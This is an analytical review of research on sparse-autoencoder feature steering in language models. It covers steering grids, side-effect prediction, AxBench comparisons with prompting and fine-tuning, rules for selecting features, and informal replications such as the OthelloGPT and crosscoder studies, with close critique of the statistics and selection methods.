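Anthropic published a fuller report in October 2024, *Evaluating Feature Steering*, in which Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues studied whether steering could reduce social bias. According to the summary in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Durmus and colleagues found a "sweet spot" of coefficients, outside which the model's capabilities got worse. They also found off-target effects and a mismatch between the contexts in which a feature fires and the behaviour that steering it produces. This report is more useful than a set of successful examples because readers learn where the method stops working and what else it changes.

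However, capabilities may stay stable inside the sweet spot only because the steering did very little there. If steering changes 2 percent of a model's answers on a multiple-choice test, the score can fall by at most two percentage points. To show that steering is both effective and safe, researchers have to report the capability score and the change in the target behaviour at each coefficient, and that change has to be large enough to matter.

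Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen go further, arguing that a standard demonstration shows a single cell of a larger table, which they call the steering grid. The columns are coefficients, and the rows are three ways of pushing the activations: along one feature, along several features at once, or along a random direction that distorts the activations by a similar amount. They filled in this grid for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and repeated the main tests on Gemma 2 2B. Their coefficients are absolute amounts, so they are on a very different scale from Anthropic's. The coefficients went up to 1,000 on Qwen but only to 10 on Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations are far smaller.

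One Qwen feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because the texts that activated it most strongly contained statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the label describes what the feature does, increasing its activation should not make disclaimers rarer. The pair asked the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it is sentient, and sampled 12 answers to each question at every steering coefficient.

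| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| Answers that the usual check flags as broken | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Disclaimers became rarer in both directions. At +500, the model often spoke like a contemplative philosopher instead. The usual check found no broken answers there, but it only catches very short answers, a word repeated six times in a row and long runs of one character. Only 12 of the 96 answers passed a stricter check for repeated five-word phrases and a narrow vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen quote a fluent answer and say that most were worse. Without that remark, the quote would have been a striking demonstration, and readers could not have known that seven in eight answers failed the stricter check.

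The corresponding Gemma result is cleaner in one respect, because nearly nine in ten answers still passed the stricter check after a similar feature was lowered by 200. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97 to 61 percent, and the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6 to 100 percent. The paper describes this as the new voice replacing the disclaimer, but since every answer used the "we" voice, most answers had both. Lowering a disclaimer feature should make disclaimers rarer, so that part of the result fits the feature's label, though the label gives no reason to expect the new voice.

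### Several features at once, and random directions

The grid's other rows test whether features have joint effects, and whether any steering of the same size would have the same effect. On Qwen, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen combined the disclaimer feature with one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder. Lowering the philosophy feature alone by 500 left practical answers, such as a recipe for tomato soup, intact. When they lowered all three features by 500, 7 of 72 answers kept their layout but filled it with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+". None of the 360 answers with five other sets of three features did this, though those sets damaged the text in other ways. On Gemma, raising three features together by 200 broke 58 percent of practical answers, while raising one of them by 200 broke none.

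Steering three features at once makes a larger total push than steering one with the same coefficient, so comparing them at equal coefficients is unfair. Raising the three Qwen features by 500 each put philosophical vocabulary into 32 of 36 practical answers, while raising one of them by 500 did so in none of 45. Raising the single feature by 1,000, which distorts the activations about as much as the three together, put such words into 25 of 45 answers. Code-filled answers also remained more common with three features after this adjustment (7 of 72 against 1 of 90), but the numbers are small and four of the seven came from the soup prompt. In a further check on Llama, lowering three features broke 5 of 24 practical answers, and an equally large push on one feature broke 3 of 24. The pair conclude that the joint effect holds only partly when the pushes are equal in size, which seems right.

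Their evidence that features differ from random directions is better. On Qwen, they tried 50 random directions of matching size and found code-filled text in only 6 of 2,400 answers. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the test for such text searches for patterns like "Vc. 100+", which seem to come from the outputs that the three features had produced. By the usual check, the random directions broke more answers than the three features did (8.5 against 4.2 percent), so on Qwen both kinds of push do damage, but the damage differs in kind. On Gemma, the usual check is enough to separate them, since random pushes broke 1.7 percent of practical answers and the three features broke 58 percent. On Llama, random pushes in the lowering direction broke none of 120 answers.

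A random control can therefore show that an effect depends on the steering direction. But in these tests the direction mostly determined how much steering disrupted the model, which doesn't show that a feature does what its label implies.

The study also sets a good example by disclosing attempts that led nowhere. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen preregistered a rule for finding features that switch cleanly from one kind of behaviour to another, and applied it to 50 Qwen features, which took 12,000 outputs. The rule picked out one feature, which they rejected after reading the outputs, and missed their own disclaimer feature. They explain that Qwen's text is already deteriorating at the strengths that change its style, so they don't take the result as evidence that such switches are rare, and they don't estimate how common the switches are. They had also predicted that the joint effect on Llama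 would appear only when they raised the features. It also appeared when they lowered them, and they report the prediction as partly wrong.

### Can researchers predict which features will steer cleanly?

If researchers could tell in advance which features steer well, they would need fewer attempts and have less opportunity to choose among the results. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (June 2026), Duan tested whether this is possible, using 300 features from each of four models. The study cites O'Brien and colleagues (2024), who improved a model's safety behaviour by steering but made unrelated capabilities worse.

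For each feature, Duan added its direction to the activations at the last token of many passages. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some were random, and some activated it weakly or not at all. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the model's scores for the possible next tokens on passage $i$, and let $\bar{\Delta}$ be the average change over all $n$ passages. The *stability* of the feature is

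$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \cos(\Delta_i, \bar{\Delta}) \right|$$

It is 1 if steering always changes the scores along the same line and near 0 if the changes have little in common. The measure of side effects is the number of later-layer features that change by more than 0.05, divided by the overall size of the change in the scores.

The division is meant to stop weak features from looking clean just because they do little, but a feature too weak to move anything past the threshold still gets a perfect zero. Duan therefore also compared groups of features with similar predicted effect sizes, which is a sensible answer to the objection about unchanged capability scores.

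The predictions used properties measurable without steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features, how often it fires with them and how directly it affects the next-token scores. They worked moderately well. For a stricter version of stability, which also penalises effects in opposite directions, the rank correlation between predicted and measured values was between 0.40 and 0.59 in the four models. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted order of the features was exactly right. Duan then ranked features that had not been used to fit the predictions, and compared the most promising with the least promising on new passages.

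| Model | Stability, best vs worst predicted | Side effects, best vs worst predicted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 vs 0.54 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 vs 0.80 | 0.68 vs 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 vs 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 vs 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 vs 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 vs 0.28 |

The screening both reduced side effects and improved stability only in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and the difference in side effects there is not statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. In the two larger models it reduced side effects but did not improve stability, and in Gemma the reduction was tiny. The best predictor also differed between models, so a researcher with a new model would first have to steer with a few hundred features to find out which predictor to use.

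The stability values may be more relevant to published demonstrations. In Gemma and Llama they were around 0.2 even for the most promising features, so a feature's effect on one passage poorly predicted its effect on another. This suggests that the result from a single prompt is weak evidence of what a feature does in general. But Duan changed only one token and did not look at generated text. Much stronger steering at every token, like that which made Claude claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge, could well have more uniform effects.

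### How many failures are there likely to be?

Nobody can count unreported failures, so the best substitute is a test in which researchers fix the concepts and prompts beforehand and record every result. Tan, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAEScientist-Bench* for 20 concepts, including Portuguese, cats and job postings, to test whether AI agents can do interpretability research. Each of ten agents had to find the best feature for each concept among the 131,072 in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. The benchmark compared the agents' picks with reference features that experts had chosen.

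A language model scored steering by rating how strongly each output expressed the concept, from 0 to 4. Tan and colleagues subtracted a baseline, which was the higher of the average ratings without steering and with a random direction of equal size, and expressed the gain as a percentage of the full scale. The experts' features scored 57.75 on average, and the most successful agent's scored 31.47.

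These are average gains, not success rates, but they limit how many attempts can have failed completely. Since no rating can exceed 4, an average gain of 57.75 percent requires at least that share of the ratings to be above zero. So at most about 42 percent of ratings can have been zero with the experts' features, and at most about 69 percent for the best agent. The true shares could be much lower, because many outputs may have expressed the concept a little.

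The agents' scores are probably the better guide to how well steering works without selection. The agents could only see which texts activate a feature, so they could not test steering and keep what worked. Some of the experts' features, however, came from a public list of steering examples. That advantage may partly explain the gap between the two scores, though the agents also made clear mistakes. On the Portuguese task, four agents chose features that produced no Portuguese on any of six prompts, but one of these features had activated more strongly on an English sentence than on its Portuguese original. Another agent's feature activated rather weakly on Portuguese and still steered slightly better than the experts' choice.

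The steering score also does not measure whether the text is still coherent. For property listings, one agent chose a feature that expressed the concept more strongly than the one two others picked, but 52.5 percent of its outputs were broken, compared with 32.5 percent for the alternative. A researcher looking for a demonstration would skip those outputs. The rates for Gemma may not hold for Claude 3 Sonnet, where the features and steering strengths were different. But with failures this common even among features chosen for a clear concept, it would be surprising if Anthropic's printed examples had worked on the first try.

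## Do these features steer worse than simpler methods, or were the wrong ones chosen?

In the best-known attempt at a rigorous comparison, which appeared in January 2025, feature steering performed far worse than other methods. Several later papers argue that it did so because the researchers steered with the wrong features. The choice of features affects the results so much that the dispute is largely about whether that choice was fair.

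### How the features lost

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested how well different methods get a model to include a given concept in its answers while still doing what the user asked. They used the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with two layers per model and 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists features with automatically written labels. To steer towards a concept, they pushed the activations along the feature with that label.

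Wu and colleagues compared this with about ten other methods. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and they put it before the user's request. Fine-tuning methods such as LoRA adjust the model itself using examples. Difference-in-means is the simple steering vector from Templeton and colleagues' comparison. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns a steering direction by training. The methods that needed examples got up to 144 per concept, half with the concept and half without.

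A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

and it is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later used the same scoring and printed some of the rated answers. When they raised an "alcohol" feature, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user to drink responsibly. The ratings were 2, 2 and 1, which gives 1.5. When they raised a "China" feature, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer scored zero because it ignored the instruction.

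In Wu and colleagues' results, prompting averaged 0.894, difference-in-means 0.239 and features 0.165. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so at least 83 percent of the answers steered with features scored zero. At least 76 percent of those steered with difference-in-means did too, so the simpler method also performed poorly. It won only about 59 percent of its comparisons with the features, counting a tie as half a win. Prompting's lead over every method that steers along a fixed direction was much larger than difference-in-means' lead over the features.

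The tuning looks fair. For each concept and each steering direction, Wu and colleagues tried 14 coefficients on five instructions, kept the best, and reported its score on five other instructions. Prompting and fine-tuning have no coefficient, so they did not benefit from this selection.

The features were at a disadvantage because most of the competing methods had used labelled examples. Wu and colleagues therefore also tested a version that used these examples to pick, for each concept, the feature whose activity best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. This raised the score for detecting concepts from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Steering did not improve (0.157), so choosing features by what they respond to was evidently not enough to make them steer better.

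Wu and colleagues also concede that the poor result partly reflects the labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. If a label is wrong, the method fails even when the feature steers well towards something else. However, the choice of concepts helped the method, because they came from a list of features and so each had a supposedly matching feature. A list from any other source would have included concepts that the dictionary lacks.

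### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attribute poor steering to the choice of features. They distinguish *input features*, which track patterns in the text the model reads, from *output features*, which change what it writes. One of their input features fires on the word "primary". Raising it a little had no effect, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school", as though continuing from "primary". An output feature for hair, at a suitable strength, produced a fairly natural sentence about a girl with messy hair.

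To find output features, they first list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most directly promotes, according to the weights the model uses to turn activations into words. They then raise the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the predicted next token. Let $r$ be the rank of the highest-ranked token from the list, $p$ its probability and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The *output score* is

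$$S = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p$$

In practice the rank hardly matters. A token with a probability of 0.01 cannot rank lower than 100th, and Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the bracketed term is almost exactly 1. The score is essentially the increase in the probability of the best listed token. The score was 0.81 for the hair feature and 0.000005 for the "primary" feature.

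Arad and colleagues tested the output score on 100 random features from every layer of both Gemma models. Without a filter, steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of the feature's listed tokens. Among features with a score of at least 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. Random subsets of the same size did no better than the full sample, so the gain doesn't come just from averaging fewer features. But the test measures something rather close to what the score measures. It shows that features making certain tokens likely after one prompt also make them appear after fifty others, which is useful but is little evidence of whether the text is any good.

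Their rerun of AxBench is a more independent test, because a language model judges the answers against the feature's label. The table gives the scores for the two layers of Gemma 2 9B. The first five rows come from Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
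| Features, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features, rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but that compares the last row with the original test, so it includes the increase from rerunning the test without filtering. On layer 31, that rerun accounts for three quarters of the improvement, and filtering alone raised the score by only 21 percent. On layer 20, filtering accounts for most of the improvement and raised the score by 86 percent. The researchers suggest that the unfiltered scores differ between the two runs because they had to sample new instructions, or because the judge is unstable. Either could also have raised the other methods' scores, but they did not rerun those methods. They also say that the filtered features reach 90.7 percent of the best comparable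 method's score on layer 20, but that figure uses LoRA's score. ReFT-r1 scored higher on that layer, and the filtered features reach 87 percent of its score.

A more serious problem is that the filter removes concepts along with features. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so discarding a feature means no longer trying to steer towards its concept. Suppose features score 0.5 on 40 of 100 concepts and 0.1 on the rest, an average of 0.26. A perfect filter would keep only the 40 and raise the average to 0.5, which beats a rival method that averages 0.4 on all 100. But the rival may well score 0.6 on those 40. In the random samples, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 percent of the features, so this could change the comparison substantially.

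The output score is still useful because researchers can use it to choose which features are worth trying before they steer with them. It requires only one run of the model per feature and no labelled examples. It supports the claim that some features steer well and that we can find them. To show that features are competitive with supervised methods, researchers would need scores for all methods on the same concepts.

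### Choosing before and after the test

Every method in AxBench involves choosing a direction, a prompt or a coefficient. Choosing features is not cherry-picking if researchers fix the rule for choosing them before seeing the test results and report the score on prompts that played no part in the choice.

Suppose 20 features all have a true steering score of 0.30, but testing on a few prompts adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.15. The best of the 20 will score about 0.58 on average, nearly double its true score, because of luck. Retesting that feature on new prompts will give about 0.30 on average.

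Arad and colleagues select features in an acceptable way. They compute the output score from a neutral prompt, without looking at the AxBench answers, and they report results for all four thresholds they tried. The full results show that the scores on layer 20 do not rise steadily with the threshold (0.001 did better than 0.01). The problem with their comparison is the unequal set of concepts, which held-out prompts cannot fix.

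### Ninety autoencoders and a new rule

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether clearer features also steer better, which would let researchers simply choose the clearest ones. They trained 90 autoencoders across three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), five architectures and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token. For each autoencoder, they averaged the automated interpretability scores and the AxBench steering scores of 100 random features.

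Wang and colleagues found a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298 (95 percent range 0.16 to 0.42) between how interpretable an autoencoder was and how well it worked for steering. This means that the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders (0.54) and absent or slightly negative among the least sparse. When they steered with only the 10 percent most interpretable features, the steering score fell by 35 percent on Gemma 2 2B and 19 percent on Gemma 2 9B, but rose by 10 percent on Qwen. One feature for the symbol π had a perfect interpretability score and a steering score of zero.

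The weak link between interpretability and steering may come partly from the scoring. Wang and colleagues give an example of a feature that is only moderately interpretable but steers well, with a score of 1.32. Its label is "words related to actions or processes in various contexts". Almost any answer contains such words, so an unsteered answer would probably have scored well too. A vague label lowers the interpretability score and makes a high concept rating easier to get, which weakens the link between the two measures even if the feature does nothing.

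They then propose their own rule for choosing features. They raise a feature tenfold on a neutral prompt and measure how much the probability of the most likely next token changes:

$$\Delta = \log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of whichever token is most likely, so the rule does not depend on what the feature makes the model output. A large change in either direction counts as promising. With this rule, the average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. With the output score, the averages were 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255, respectively.

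They selected the features on the test set, which is a problem even though they chose the coefficients properly on separate prompts. For each autoencoder, they formed several sets of features with large changes, such as the top one, two, three, four or five in each direction. They then tested how well each set steered and kept the best one.

With sets this small, picking the best one can raise the score a lot even if the rule is worthless. Suppose one feature in ten steers well and scores 1.4, the others score zero, and the rule puts the features in random order. The average feature scores 0.14, but the best of the ten sets just described will average about 0.50, which is more than Wang and colleagues achieved on any model. My invented scores are probably more extreme than real ones, and some of their sets were larger, so the rule may still have some merit. The published gains don't show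 how much, because Wang and colleagues used sets of the same size for the output score but do not describe taking the best of several sets for it too.

The headline comparison is also too favourable to the new rule. Wang and colleagues report a 52.52 percent improvement over the output score, but that number is the average difference between the two rules' percentage gains over unfiltered features. Going by the average scores above, the new rule beats the output score by 41, 37 and 13 percent on the three models, or about 30 percent on average.

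After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering dropped to 0.08, and Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't predict how well the most useful features steer. But keeping the best of several tiny sets makes the steering scores depend heavily on luck, which weakens any correlation. The correlation before selection, 0.298, doesn't have this problem, so it is more trustworthy.

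### A reversal with better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen claim in the title of their May 2026 paper that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines". Their main change was to the feature labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with words such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in others. After dropping rare tags and features with an output score below 0.001, they kept the 50 best matches and used those features to steer Gemma 2 9B on AxBench instructions.

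On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original AxBench test, roughly 0.6. (The paper plots these results but does not list the averages.) That is far above the original scores for features and for difference-in-means, so the paper's title is accurate for some baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen state that prompting still did better, and they could not get Llama 3.1 8B to steer well with the same method.

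Their selection was mostly careful. They tuned the rule using steering results from only layer 32 and seven of the forums, and held out layer 17 and the other four forums. They chose each feature's coefficient by cross-validation, so they never scored a coefficient on the prompts they had used to choose it.

The baselines did not get the same treatment. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on their new concepts but took the LoRA score from the old ones. LoRA would probably have improved on the new concepts too, since prompting did and "baseball" is an easier target than many automatically written labels. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 coefficients per feature and chose among them using 15 prompts at a time, compared with 14 coefficients and five prompts in AxBench. They justify their tuning by saying that Wu and colleagues used one coefficient for all features, but according to the AxBench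 paper, Wu and colleagues chose the coefficient separately for every concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen's best evidence comes from comparing feature steering with prompting on the same concepts. With random Neuronpedia features and labels, prompting was much better at getting the concept into the answer. With the new pairs of features and labels, that gap nearly closed, and steering was still worse mostly in fluency and following the instruction. Easier concepts can't explain this by themselves, because both methods were tested on the same ones. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that their chosen features steered better than random ones when both kept their old Neuronpedia labels, even without the output score. Bad labels and badly chosen features therefore probably both contributed to the poor result in AxBench.

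The judge may have contributed a little as well. When a "cavalry" feature made the model rewrite a sentence about a chicken to be about a horse, the judge gave the concept a score of zero. But in a small trial with students, Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence that the judge favours some methods over others.

Whether prompting is a fair comparison for steering depends on the purpose. Developers trained these models to follow instructions, so it is unsurprising that prompting works. If the goal is to control a model, it still makes sense to use whatever works best. But steering can also test whether a label describes what a feature does, even if a prompt would produce better text. Jørgensen and Hansen lean towards this second use and describe steering as controlled damage to the model.

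### Why activity is a poor guide

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) gives a theoretical reason for these mixed results. Researchers usually find features by observing how their activity varies with some behaviour in ordinary text, but then steer with them by pushing activations to values that ordinary text may never produce.

Guo and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the model, observed activity cannot determine even the direction of an intervention's effect when the intervention pushes activations outside the range of variation in the observed texts. In a simplified version of one of their examples, two activations always have the same value in natural text, but the output depends only on the second. The first therefore predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone does nothing. Natural text cannot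 reveal this because the two activations never differ there.

The model's own gradients supply the missing information. A gradient $\nabla F$ gives the rate at which an output $F$ changes with each activation. Multiplying it by the planned change in the activations, $\Delta$, and averaging over prompts gives the predicted effect:

$$\alpha = \text{average of } \Delta \cdot \nabla F$$

Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, both Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, with 11 tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. When they switched off single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91 to 97 percent of the cases where there was any effect. A linear probe on the feature's activity was right in only 17 to 35 percent. The probe did worse than a coin toss mainly because it uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for a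 feature that fires only earlier in the prompt, and they count that as wrong. The gradient would very likely still do better in a comparison more lenient to the probe, but by less.

They also used the gradient to choose features on one set of prompts and switched them off on another, which is the legitimate procedure. The chosen sets had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation or by probe in every combination of model and task. They disclose that they designed this comparison after seeing their overall results, but before running it. They also disclose that they picked their opening example afterwards, under a rule that required their method to win. In that example, the top-ranked feature for a question about Turkey does almost nothing and the 23rd matters more.

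This is a good reason to prefer rules like the output score, which measure what happens when a feature changes. The proof shows only that choosing features by activity can fail, so it does not contradict Jørgensen and Hansen, who found good steering features mainly that way. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that taking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice for steering, and suggests adding features with similar directions. The gradient worked well for pushes about as large as a feature's natural maximum, but was very inaccurate for most features at five times that size. Anthropic's best-known demonstrations used five and ten times the maximum.

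A small change to a comparison that Wu and colleagues ran in AxBench would settle most of the dispute. They used labelled examples to pick the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept. A new version could take the ten best detectors, choose among them by output score or gradient, and tune the coefficient on separate prompts. The concepts would come from a list made without looking at the dictionary, every method would be tested on all of them, and a concept with no usable feature would count as a failure. I expect features would do clearly better than they did in AxBench and perhaps beat difference-in-means, but no results so far suggest they would match prompting.

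## What have replication reports on forums and in papers found?

Researchers often check sparse autoencoder results in forum posts, company updates and comment threads rather than in formal papers. These reports have confirmed that several models contain interpretable features, but they have also corrected some well-known conclusions. They range from careful studies to quick experiments by one person, so readers need to ask the same questions about them as about the original papers, starting with how many features the researchers looked at and how they chose them.

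### The informal record

Most of the posts are on the Alignment Forum or LessWrong, a related discussion site that covers more topics. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish informal updates. Anthropic asks readers of its series, Circuits Updates, to treat the results like those of a colleague sharing some thoughts "for a few minutes at a lab meeting", wording it used in July 2024 and still used in June 2026. Google DeepMind borrowed the format for its first progress update in 2024. The team lists replications and negative results among the contents and warns that it expects to be wrong about some of them.

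Such updates can include results too small for a paper. Anthropic had proposed "ghost grads", an extra term in the training loss meant to revive dead features. DeepMind's team tried it and found it worked less well than resampling, the older method of giving dead features new starting weights. Multiplying the extra term by the share of dead features made it competitive, but the team saw no compelling reason to switch. The team also tried several other suggestions from Anthropic and adopted only one.

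In a July 2024 update, Anthropic reported trying to reproduce a result from one of its own early papers on one-layer models and finding it unexpectedly sensitive to training details. The same update tested the sensitivity of the opening features from *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The three features that the team could test mostly failed to fire on passages that Claude had rated as highly relevant. The tourist attractions feature, for example, did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat. All three were still among the most responsive tenth of features for their concepts. This is an important qualification of some of the best-known examples, and it appeared in an update that Anthropic asks readers not to treat as a mature paper.

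Researchers can publish replication reports quickly on forums. They often release their code and answer questions in the comments, sometimes with new experiments. But forum posts don't have to be reviewed before publication, and researchers often decide what counts as success while doing the work. Results reported in comments are also hard to cite and easy to miss.

The word "replication" is used loosely. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, written by a member of another team that had done similar work, calls the similarity between the two teams' methods "a form of replication". The similarity shows that more than one lab used the method, but both teams had followed the same earlier forum post, and arriving at the same method does not test the other team's claims.

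### Six of the first eight features

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, published on 4 October 2023, Bricken and colleagues claimed that an autoencoder applied to a one-layer model could find interpretable features that did not correspond to single neurons. Later that month, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda tested this claim on a one-layer model with 2,048 neurons. He released the trained autoencoders and what he called "scrappy" code in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*.

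Nanda's replication supported the claim. He looked at the first eight features that were not extremely rare, and six seemed interpretable. About 92 percent of all the features that were not extremely rare were spread over many neurons, so the autoencoder had not simply recovered individual neurons.

Taking the first eight features is a reasonable way to avoid cherry-picking, but eight is a small sample. By the formula used earlier for random samples, six clear features out of eight is compatible with a true share between 41 and 93 percent. Nanda says he did not study the question rigorously. The sample also excludes the 60 percent of the dictionary that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, where features did not seem interpretable. If three quarters of the remaining features are clear and none of the excluded ones are, clear features make up about 30 percent of the whole dictionary.

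In the comparable autoencoder from Bricken and colleagues, only 7 percent of features were this rare and another 4 percent were dead. Nanda suspected that his simpler way of resetting features explained the difference. He also noticed that the encoder weights of nearly all the rare features pointed in the same direction. Readers proposed explanations in the comments, such as that these features were dying, and Nanda replied with further results from a two-layer model. In a later Circuits Update, Anthropic credited his replication with the observation about the encoder weights.

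### Nine board features, or 33

An autoencoder can find interpretable features and still miss the ones a researcher needs. Aizi tested this in 2024 with OthelloGPT, a small language model trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had found that linear probes could read the state of the board from the model's activations. Aizi trained his own version and confirmed that probes could read 180 of 192 possible facts about the board (each of the 64 squares can be empty, the player's own or the opponent's). He then checked how many of the 180 had a matching feature in an autoencoder with 1,024 features.

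A feature counted as a match for a fact if it scored above 0.9 at distinguishing boards where the fact was true from boards where it was false. The score is the chance that the feature is more active on a random board where the fact is true than on a random board where it is false, so guessing would score 0.5. Only nine facts had a match, and all nine were about whether a square was empty.

The list existed before anyone looked for matches, like the London boroughs in Anthropic's coverage test, but the result still depended on other choices. Commenters suggested looking at earlier layers and giving the encoder and decoder separate weights. When Aizi tried this, the number of matches rose from 9 to 33, or 18 percent of the list. He added the new number at the top of the post, but the title and conclusion still give the old one, so anyone who cites the post by its title repeats the outdated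 figure.

Another possible problem was that Aizi's model was rather weak. It predicted an illegal move about 5 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent for the original OthelloGPT. However, a second team reported in the comments that it had trained autoencoders on the original model and found "extremely similar results". That team had not yet written up its work and, having seen the post, no longer thought it needed to, so the best evidence against this objection exists only as a comment.

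Some commenters questioned the list itself, because an autoencoder may represent combinations of squares more efficiently than single squares. One of Aizi's features, for instance, fired when five neighbouring squares in a column were all white. If many features work like this, the dictionary could contain most of the information about the board without having a feature for each square. Aizi replied that this possibility was part of what interested him. A model can contain concepts that people understand, and an autoencoder can find interpretable features in it that don't match those concepts. He also said he meant the result as a single demonstration, and he toned down the claims in his introduction.

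Researchers have since used board games to compare types of autoencoder, because the facts that a good dictionary might contain are known in advance. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about OthelloGPT. It finds that autoencoders give more robust and better separated insights than linear probes, which mainly detect what is useful for classification. This does not contradict Aizi's result, because a method can describe some of a model's structure very clearly and still miss most of the items on a given list.

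### A replication that reproduced an artefact

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that works on the activations of two models at once. Each feature has one strength but two directions, one for each model. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues looked for changes that fine-tuning makes to a model by comparing the lengths of each feature's two directions. If the direction for the original "base" model has almost no length, the feature seems to exist only in the fine-tuned "chat" model.

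A team that included Nanda soon repeated this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and released the code and weights. As in the original work, the features fell mostly into three groups. About 225 seemed specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model, while both models shared most of the rest. The team looked closely at only a handful of features and said it had cherry-picked the most interesting ones. It also wondered whether its training set-up had caused the imbalance between chat-specific and base-specific features.

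The problem turned out to be larger than that. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the training loss can make a shared concept look specific to one model. For each feature, the loss includes the penalty

$$f \left( |d_{\text{base}}| + |d_{\text{chat}}| \right)$$

where $f$ is the feature's strength and the bars stand for the lengths of its two directions. Suppose a concept is present in both models at strength 2, with directions of length 1. A single shared feature costs 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that always fire together cost 2 × 1 + 2 × 1, which is also 4. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so training has no reason to prefer the shared feature. The penalty can also shrink a direction to zero when a concept is present in the base model but weaker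 there.

Minder and colleagues trained their own crosscoders on the same two Gemma models and measured how much of the base model's activations each chat-only feature could explain. By their thresholds, most of the 3,176 features classified as chat-only in the original type of crosscoder were not specific to the chat model. They found similar effects in the open crosscoder from 2024 and in Llama models.

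They also ran a test that did not depend on those thresholds. They added chat features to the base model's activations, fed the result into the chat model's later layers, and compared the predictions with those of the ordinary chat model. In the original type of crosscoder, the features that looked most chat-specific by length closed the gap between the predictions no better than the features that looked least chat-specific. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active features directly instead of using the length penalty. In this version, the top half of the features closed 50 percent of the gap near the start of an answer, while the bottom half closed only 6 percent.

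The 2024 replication succeeded, but the conclusion people drew from it was partly wrong. The replication used the same kind of loss as the original, so it also reproduced the artefact. A replication with new data and code shows that a pattern is real, but the pattern may come from the method rather than the model.

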